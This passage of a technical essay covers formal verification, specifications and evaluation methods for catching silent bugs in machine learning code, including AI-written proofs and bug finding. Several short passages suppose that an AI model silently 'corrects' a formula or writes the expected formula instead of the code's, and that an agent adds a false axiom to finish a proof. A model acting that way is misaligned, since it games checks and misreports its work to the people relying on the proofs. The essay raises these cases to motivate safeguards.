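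AI models write unfaithful statements more often on some tasks than on others. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that wrote Lean versions of graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements as valid, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In a separate study of specifications for programs, language models used as judges missed a quarter of the failures. Better models will probably improve these figures, but the remaining failures will be hard to spot because they produce no error message.

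### Taking the specification from something that already exists

Part of the answer to the critics is to give AI models less freedom over what they prove. The study by Anthropic and Theorem did this by taking the specifications from existing fuzz tests and by proving theorems about the compiled programs, so Claude could not introduce an error into a theorem by misreading the source code. Leip argues for working on compiled code for the same reason. Doing so also means that the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

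Theorem's *lf-lean* applies the idea to translation. A program reads source code in Rocq and generates a theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. AI models then write the translation and the proof. Theorem translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook this way with about two person-days of human work, and estimates that translating them by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years. Theorem argues that much ordinary programming also consists of changing code without changing what it does. The refactor that reversed OpenAI's reward was supposed to be such a change.

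When people need a separate model of a program, they can prove or test that the two agree. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a bug that engineers found while modelling a blockchain rule in Rocq, before anyone had written the code. They later proved that the C++ function for the rule's checks matches their model. Lorica reports that Microsoft researchers use a tool called Aeneas to translate a cryptography library from Rust into Lean, so an AI model doesn't have to interpret the code. AI helps with the proofs, and experts remain responsible for the important specifications.

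Testing the model is less work and suits much larger programs. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy functions of CPython into Lean line by line. One function calculates how many numbers a Python range contains. For a range from lo up to but not including hi, the formula is

1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step

where the division drops any remainder. From 0 to 10 in steps of 3, it gives 1 + 9/3 = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. CPython does this calculation with C's unsigned arithmetic, which wraps around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. The Lean copy does the same. A copy that used ordinary whole numbers would look cleaner, but it could not reveal a bug caused by wrapping.

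The agents test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before they try to prove anything, and a second agent reviews the result. So far 4,071 functions have passed, which is 16% of CPython. The work has also led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Since most training scripts run on CPython, it is closer to the machine learning stack than libexpat is.

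Tolmach and Klaus recommend the same kind of comparison as a low-effort check. They prefer a mechanical translator to an AI model because fixing a mistake in a translation rule fixes it for every program, while an AI model may make a new mistake each time.

None of these methods covers what people leave out of the formal model. Runtime Verification analysed the KelpDAO incident of April 2026, in which attackers stole $292 million of cryptocurrency. Every audited component on the blockchain met its specification, but the systems around them were compromised. Anthropic's misrouted requests were a similar but harmless case, since a proof about the model's arithmetic would have held on the wrong server too. Even software with proofs can therefore contain bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime, and Symbolic Software's *We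 Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) concerns vulnerabilities in cryptography libraries.

Proofs also still take work. Runtime Verification tried to verify code with a known vulnerability. The code makes one pass to count how much space the data needs and another to write the data. The company proved the central fact, that the count is never too low, but its proof of the full theorem is still missing four lemmas. It names reasoning about loops as one of the difficulties, which is part of the proof work rather than the specification.

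### Which parts of a machine learning proof AI can write

The gap between a specification and what people need is narrower for machine learning code than for most software, because much of the code has to match a slower or simpler version, such as the single-device model or the uncompiled program. In these cases, nobody needs an AI model to infer what the code is for.

AI-written proofs could help most where such a specification already exists but people lacked the time or patience to finish the proofs. For example, TorchLean needs a gradient proof for every new operation, and TensorRight needed human help with some of XLA's rewrite rules. An AI model can attempt both tasks at little risk, since a bad attempt fails the check.

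Definitions need more care because they are part of the trusted base. People wrote TrainVerify's definitions by hand, and an AI model could probably draft more of them in minutes. But if it defined an operation as the textbook does and PyTorch handled negative dimensions differently, TrainVerify could accept a faulty plan. Someone would have to test each definition against PyTorch, as Andrews and Zhang test their copies against Python. An agent should also not be free to add axioms, since it might finish a proof about averages by adding a false one, such as x/x = 1.

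A new training objective is the hardest case because the researchers' notes are the only specification, and they can be wrong. The loss formula in OpenAI's paper, for example, is missing a minus sign. An AI model formalising that formula might restore the sign without reporting the change, and its specification would then be better than the paper's. But the same kind of correction would hide bugs if the model were describing code. Asked to describe the refactored program that trained GPT-2 on the reversed reward, the model might write down the expected formula instead of the one in the code. The proof would then succeed even though the program still rewarded the worst text.

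## How to test whether specifications catch the bugs that matter

TrainVerify rejected all 14 faulty plans its makers gave it, RACER found 82 kernel bugs, and Plumbline found 61 problems in training runs. These results show that the tools work on some real bugs, but the results aren't comparable, and none measures what share of a team's own bugs the tool would catch.

### What to measure

That share is the product of two numbers:

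overall detection = reach × detection within reach

A method's reach is the share of bugs on which it can give any verdict, and its detection within reach is the share of those bugs that it catches. Suppose a framework has 200 silent bugs. An equivalence checker can give a verdict on 30 of them and catches 27, so it catches 0.15 × 0.9 = 13.5% of the total. Cruder run-time checks can give a verdict on 120 and catch only half of those, but that is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the total. Even if the equivalence checker caught every bug within its reach, it would catch only three more.

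Papers about tools usually report the detection rate for bugs within the tool's reach, which is higher than the rate for all bugs. For example, torchtest2 detected 78% of injected bugs. Of the 18 public errors from the TrainCheck study, 3 were within its reach. If it detected those at the same rate, its overall detection rate would be about 13%.

False alarms matter more when bugs are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 code changes contain a silent bug, and a tool catches 8 of them but also raises an alarm on 2% of the other 990. That makes about 20 false alarms, so only 8 of about 28 alarms are real. False alarms can also inflate a detection rate, because a tool that always raises an alarm catches every bug. Gwardys found that the original torchtest library flagged 64% of the faulty models but also 24% of the healthy ones. The detection rate fell to 40% when Gwardys ignored alarms that the healthy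 version of the same model also triggered.

A checker that issues proofs can also accept faulty code. *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, by Regehr and Livinskii, describes a way to test for this in Alive2, which tries to prove that an optimisation by the LLVM compiler is correct. They generated a random function, changed it slightly, and ran both versions to confirm that the results differed. They then ran Alive2 on the pair, and if it accepted the change, it had a bug. TrainVerify's developers could do the same by altering one operation in a correct plan, confirming on a few numerical inputs that the output changes, and checking whether TrainVerify accepts the altered plan.

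A method takes computing time, as well as people's time to write the rules and read the alarms. Anthropic reviewed the reports from its property-testing agent more laboriously than it would have for its own code, to avoid sending maintainers false alarms. Labour figures also go out of date quickly. Category Labs spent four person-weeks on a Rocq proof in July 2025 and now expects that AI could cut this to less than one. That is a guess, because it hasn't repeated the work, so a study should log the hours. It should keep logging them for months as the code changes, because a specification that takes a day to write could also take a day a week to repair.

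Severity is the hardest thing to measure. Alperen Keles, a software testing researcher who filed over 500 bug reports in about a month, wonders in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (2026) whether bugs that billions of users never hit were important in the first place. This argument is weaker for silent bugs, which people can hit without knowing it, as users of gradient accumulation did for years. Damage is a better guide to severity than the number of complaints. A checker that catches 40 bugs that each waste 10 GPU-hours saves 400 GPU-hours, while one that catches only 2 bugs that each waste 10,000 GPU-hours saves 20,000.

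### Why the existing numbers are hard to trust

Most of the evidence comes from people testing their own tools on bugs they chose. Even collections labeled "real" may not faithfully represent real bugs. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, by Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, examines five public collections of deep learning faults taken from Stack Overflow and GitHub. Three came from teams that needed bugs to evaluate their own debugging or repair tools.

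Of the 490 faults, 305 were suitable for the study. Jahangirova and colleagues compared each one with the original post or code change and applied four conditions:

- The faulty code matches the original.
- The fix matches the original fix.
- The training data is the data that the original used.
- The data is realistic.

Only 47 of the 305 faults (15.4%) met all four criteria. In one, the programmer had rescaled the training labels by mistake, probably meaning to rescale the test data. Correcting this raised accuracy from 10% to 95%. The benchmark's "fix" also changed two activation functions and the batch size, so a tool could get credit for flagging a correct line. In another, the programmer had trained a model on a file of chemical toxicity data. The benchmark's makers didn't have the file, so they took the target values printed in the post, arranged them in eight columns and used them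 as the whole dataset.

Jahangirova and colleagues then dropped the two conditions on data for bugs in tensor shapes, where the data hardly matters, and tried to reproduce 90 faults, succeeding with 49. Their study covers programs written with a framework, so it doesn't directly discredit the collections of framework bugs behind TrainVerify or TrainCheck, but nobody has checked those collections in the same way.

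Injected bugs don't have to be reconstructed, but they include only bugs that somebody thought of. A tool's author can also unintentionally tune it to the test. The first version of torchtest2 passed its own test suite but reported failures on 21 of 103 healthy models. After Gwardys fixed the problems this revealed, it reported failures on 4, or about 4%. On the 191 models that Gwardys had kept out of the tuning, the rate was 6%, and only that figure is a fair estimate for a new user's model.

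Small samples make the rates imprecise. TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 errors, or 90%. A standard way to calculate a 95% interval for such a rate is Wilson's formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of bugs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, this becomes

(0.996 ± 0.163) / 1.192

which gives a range from 70% to 97%. If TrainCheck had detected 180 of 200 errors, the range would be 85% to 93%. torchtest2's reach is even less certain, since 3 of 18 gives a range from 6% to 39%. These intervals cover only the luck of the draw. They assume that the bugs are a random sample of the bugs a user will meet, which none of these collections is.

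Hindsight is harder to correct for. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) examined a claim that random testing had missed a subtle bug in Rust's regular expression library. Given a pattern that matches either "b" or any character followed by "abb", the library found only the "b" in "zabb" when it should have matched the whole string. matklad wrote a new random tester that found the bug, but calls this a very weak argument, having known which bug to look for. The tester also found a different bug in the same version of the library, which matklad considers somewhat better evidence.

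Anyone who explains today how a specification would have caught OpenAI's reversed reward already knows the bug, which makes it easy to write the one rule it breaks. A team writing rules beforehand has to choose among thousands of possible rules and may spend its time on the wrong ones.

### What happened when people attacked verified software

There is better evidence about proofs in other kinds of software, because outsiders have tried to break that software. Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Each program has only one correct result, so any disagreement between compilers reveals a bug. Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, and all 11 compilers they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

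One of the 11 was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The first silent error they found in it was in the translation of

−1 <= (1 && x)

The right side is 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the result should be 1. The program CompCert compiled returned 0. This bug and five like it were in a part of CompCert that the proof didn't cover, the front end, which first processes the C code.

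Another problem was in the specification. CompCert reserved 44,432 bytes of memory with a PowerPC instruction whose 16-bit field was too small for that number. CompCert's mathematical description of the processor omitted the limit, so the proof didn't rule out the instruction. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it, so this error wasn't silent.

Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisations, but they found optimisation bugs in all the other compilers they tested. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong translations using Csmith. This is strong evidence that the proof worked, within what Csmith can test. Csmith's programs don't include floating-point arithmetic, for example, which makes up most of the computation in machine learning code.

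*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, found through code review and testing. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned incorrect results. According to the researchers, as quoted by Faria (2017) in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, all the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools or the shim layer, which is unverified code connecting the verified program to the rest of the system. They found none in the verified protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking there.

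A specification can require too little. The MIT lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* give the example of whether a system must carry out each request at most once. Suppose a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter, gets no reply and sends the request again. If the specification doesn't require the server to carry out the request at most once, a server that adds 2 still meets it.

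The most recent attack was on lean-zip, the compression library whose proof AI agents maintained. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, then asked the agent to break it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105 million executions, and found two bugs.

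One bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program needs to run and that is part of its trusted base. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n. If a file lists a false size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around and the runtime reserves only 23. The program can then write past the end of that space. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger this bug, which affected every version of Lean 4. The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which had no theorems. The parser used the size listed in a file without checking it, so a small file with a listed size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made it run out of memory and crash.

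The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but that is weaker evidence for the proof than it looks, because Lean is designed to prevent such errors even in unproved code. The archive parser, for example, had no proof and no memory errors of its own. Searching for files that changed after being compressed and decompressed would have been a better test of lean-zip's main theorem.

In all three studies, the bugs were in code that the proofs didn't cover or in something that the proofs assumed. For TrainVerify, these places would include the GPU kernels and the program that nnScaler generates from a verified plan. A fair test should count bugs there as misses, because they still affect a team that relies on the proof. Extending the proof may also help. After Yang and colleagues reported the bugs they found, CompCert's main developer expanded its verified part to include the tricky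 conversions between number types.

### Asking a model to look for bugs

A team can also skip specifications and ask an AI model to find bugs in the source code, which takes less work because it requires no rules, proofs or tests. In December 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of four ways to use models to find logic bugs, which occur when a program breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Most silent bugs in machine learning code are of this kind.

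*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers collected 21 bugs that developers had disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database SQLite, eight in image-png, which reads PNG images, and four in the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each fix. To score, the model had to submit an input on which the old and fixed versions gave different results. It had three runs for each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. In the blind setting it had only the code, while in the informed setting it also had the rule that the bug broke.

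| Method | Bugs found, blind | Bugs found, informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review: the model reads the code and looks for bugs | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs: the model argues that the code is correct, without a proof checker | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution, which runs the code on symbols instead of numbers | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing, with the model's help | 0 | 1 |

The simplest methods did best. Even under symbolic execution, the model found all 13 bugs by reading the code, and the symbolic engine confirmed only two of them. Code review and informal proofs are too close to rank, since one found three more bugs than the other without the rule but one fewer with it.

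Supplying the rule made a much larger difference. It nearly doubled the number of bugs that code review found and raised the number that informal proofs found from 8 to all 21. This is some of the best evidence for writing specifications, even for a team that never intends to prove anything. But the test relied on hindsight, because the researchers knew which rule each bug broke and supplied only that one. A real specification would contain many rules that the code obeys, and it might lack the one that the bug breaks.

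Models are also improving quickly at finding bugs without help. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Opus 5.5 found 13, according to *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, a Russian news report on the test (Antipov, 2026). Some of this improvement may come from memory, because newer models recall some of the old bugs.

The test has other limits. Twenty-one bugs is a small sample, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so the scores don't include false alarms. All four programs run on one machine and give a definite output for each input, but a bug in a training framework might appear only when the code runs on eight GPUs, and might change the loss by less than rounding does. The test also didn't include machine-checked proofs like those in Anthropic's study of 123 libraries, so it doesn't show that code review is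 better than formal verification.

Antipov also reports 316 bugs outside the benchmark, in old versions of the programs, of which 189 were already known or fixed. In current software, informal proofs revealed over a hundred faults in Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them. One fault, present since 2020, made the verifier accept a dangerous memory read because it applied a pointer rule to a 32-bit comparison where the rule doesn't hold. These bugs are better evidence than the 21 because nobody could have supplied the answer. They also show that a checker in daily use can fail to raise alarms for years.

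Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, in which a model writes its assumptions into the code as assertions and a fuzzer tries to violate them. On two benchmarks, it found 34% to 370% more bugs than leading AI agents, including the winner of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Fuzzing did far worse in Anthropic's test. One likely reason for the difference is that CODE-AUGUR's fuzzer gets feedback when an input comes close to violating an assertion, which guides its choice of new inputs.

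Telling an agent to use formal methods may achieve very little, however. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, danluu had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a version of zstd under 26 instructions, such as to use Lean, to use fuzzing, or to "make no mistakes", with 80 runs per instruction at each level of effort. No instruction stood out, and giving no extra instruction worked better than average. The agents told to use formal methods mostly proved irrelevant properties. Agents also wrote weak tests. For instance, they used four identical streams to test a feature that handles four data streams, which can't reveal that the program has swapped two of them. Hugging Face's test of gradient accumulation had the same flaw.

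danluu measured whether the finished programs worked, which is a different task from finding bugs in existing code. But the experiment has a feature that most tool evaluations lack. danluu wrote down predictions before running it, including a 52% guess that formal methods would do no better than the rest.

### A trial with the rules fixed in advance

A convincing trial would test specifications on bugs that nobody knows about when the specifications are written. It could cover four frameworks: Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed for distributed training, Hugging Face's transformers for models and training loops, and vLLM for serving. Before the trial starts, the specification writers would publish their specifications, including every tolerance and setting. For the next year, they could repair a specification that stops running because the framework has changed, but they couldn't add new ones. They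 would log every hour they spend.

At the start of each quarter, four methods examine the same version of each framework, with the same budget:

| Method | What it gets |
|---|---|
| Plain AI reviewer | The source code and a request to find silent bugs |
| AI reviewer with rules | The same, plus the published rules |
| AI-written tests | The source code, from which the model infers properties and tests them, as in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* |
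| Automatic checks | The published rules, which tools check by proof where possible and otherwise by running the code |

All four use the same AI model wherever they need one. The difference between the two reviewers then measures how much written rules help, and the difference between the reviewer with rules and the automatic checks measures how much it helps to enforce those rules by machine.

The organisers keep the reports secret for 90 days, except for urgent security problems. Meanwhile, people with no stake in any of the methods collect the silent bugs that users and maintainers find and fix on their own. They read the commit logs as well as the issue trackers, because many bugs are missing from the trackers, and they keep only bugs that were already in the version the methods examined. A method gets credit for a bug if its report described the fault. Nobody had published these bugs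 when the methods ran, so no method could benefit from hindsight or from a model having memorised them.

After the 90 days, the organisers send the remaining reports to the maintainers. Some will be false alarms, and others real bugs that nobody else had found. People who don't know which method produced each report should judge which are real. The organisers count the real bugs separately from the main sample, because including them would favour whichever method reported the most.

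The main sample should contain about 200 bugs. If a method caught 60 of them, the 95% interval for its detection rate would run from 24% to 37%, which is narrow enough to be useful. Collecting that many bugs in a year seems feasible but not certain. Li and colleagues found 116 silent bugs in PyTorch's compiler alone over two years, and Gu and colleagues found 90 silent errors in two serving engines. For each bug, the organisers should also record which methods could have given a verdict, so that they can report separately what share of the bugs each method could check and what share of those it caught.

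To measure severity, someone has to reproduce each bug and estimate the damage before learning which methods caught it. At Jahangirova and colleagues' success rate, reproducing 200 bugs would require starting with about 370. The organisers could improve on that rate by saving the exact software versions at each scan, which only one of the five older collections specified for each bug. Bugs that appear only on hundreds of GPUs will still be too expensive to reproduce. They should stay in the sample with a rough estimate of the damage, because leaving them out would remove some of the most damaging bugs.

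The organisers should also decide in advance what would count as failure. A sensible measure is the GPU time each method saves per dollar, including the cost of writing and repairing the rules and reading false alarms. If the automatic checks save no more than the reviewer without rules, a team would do better to spend the money on more review. If the reviewer with rules does as well as the automatic checks, the team should write the specification but needn't build tools to enforce it.
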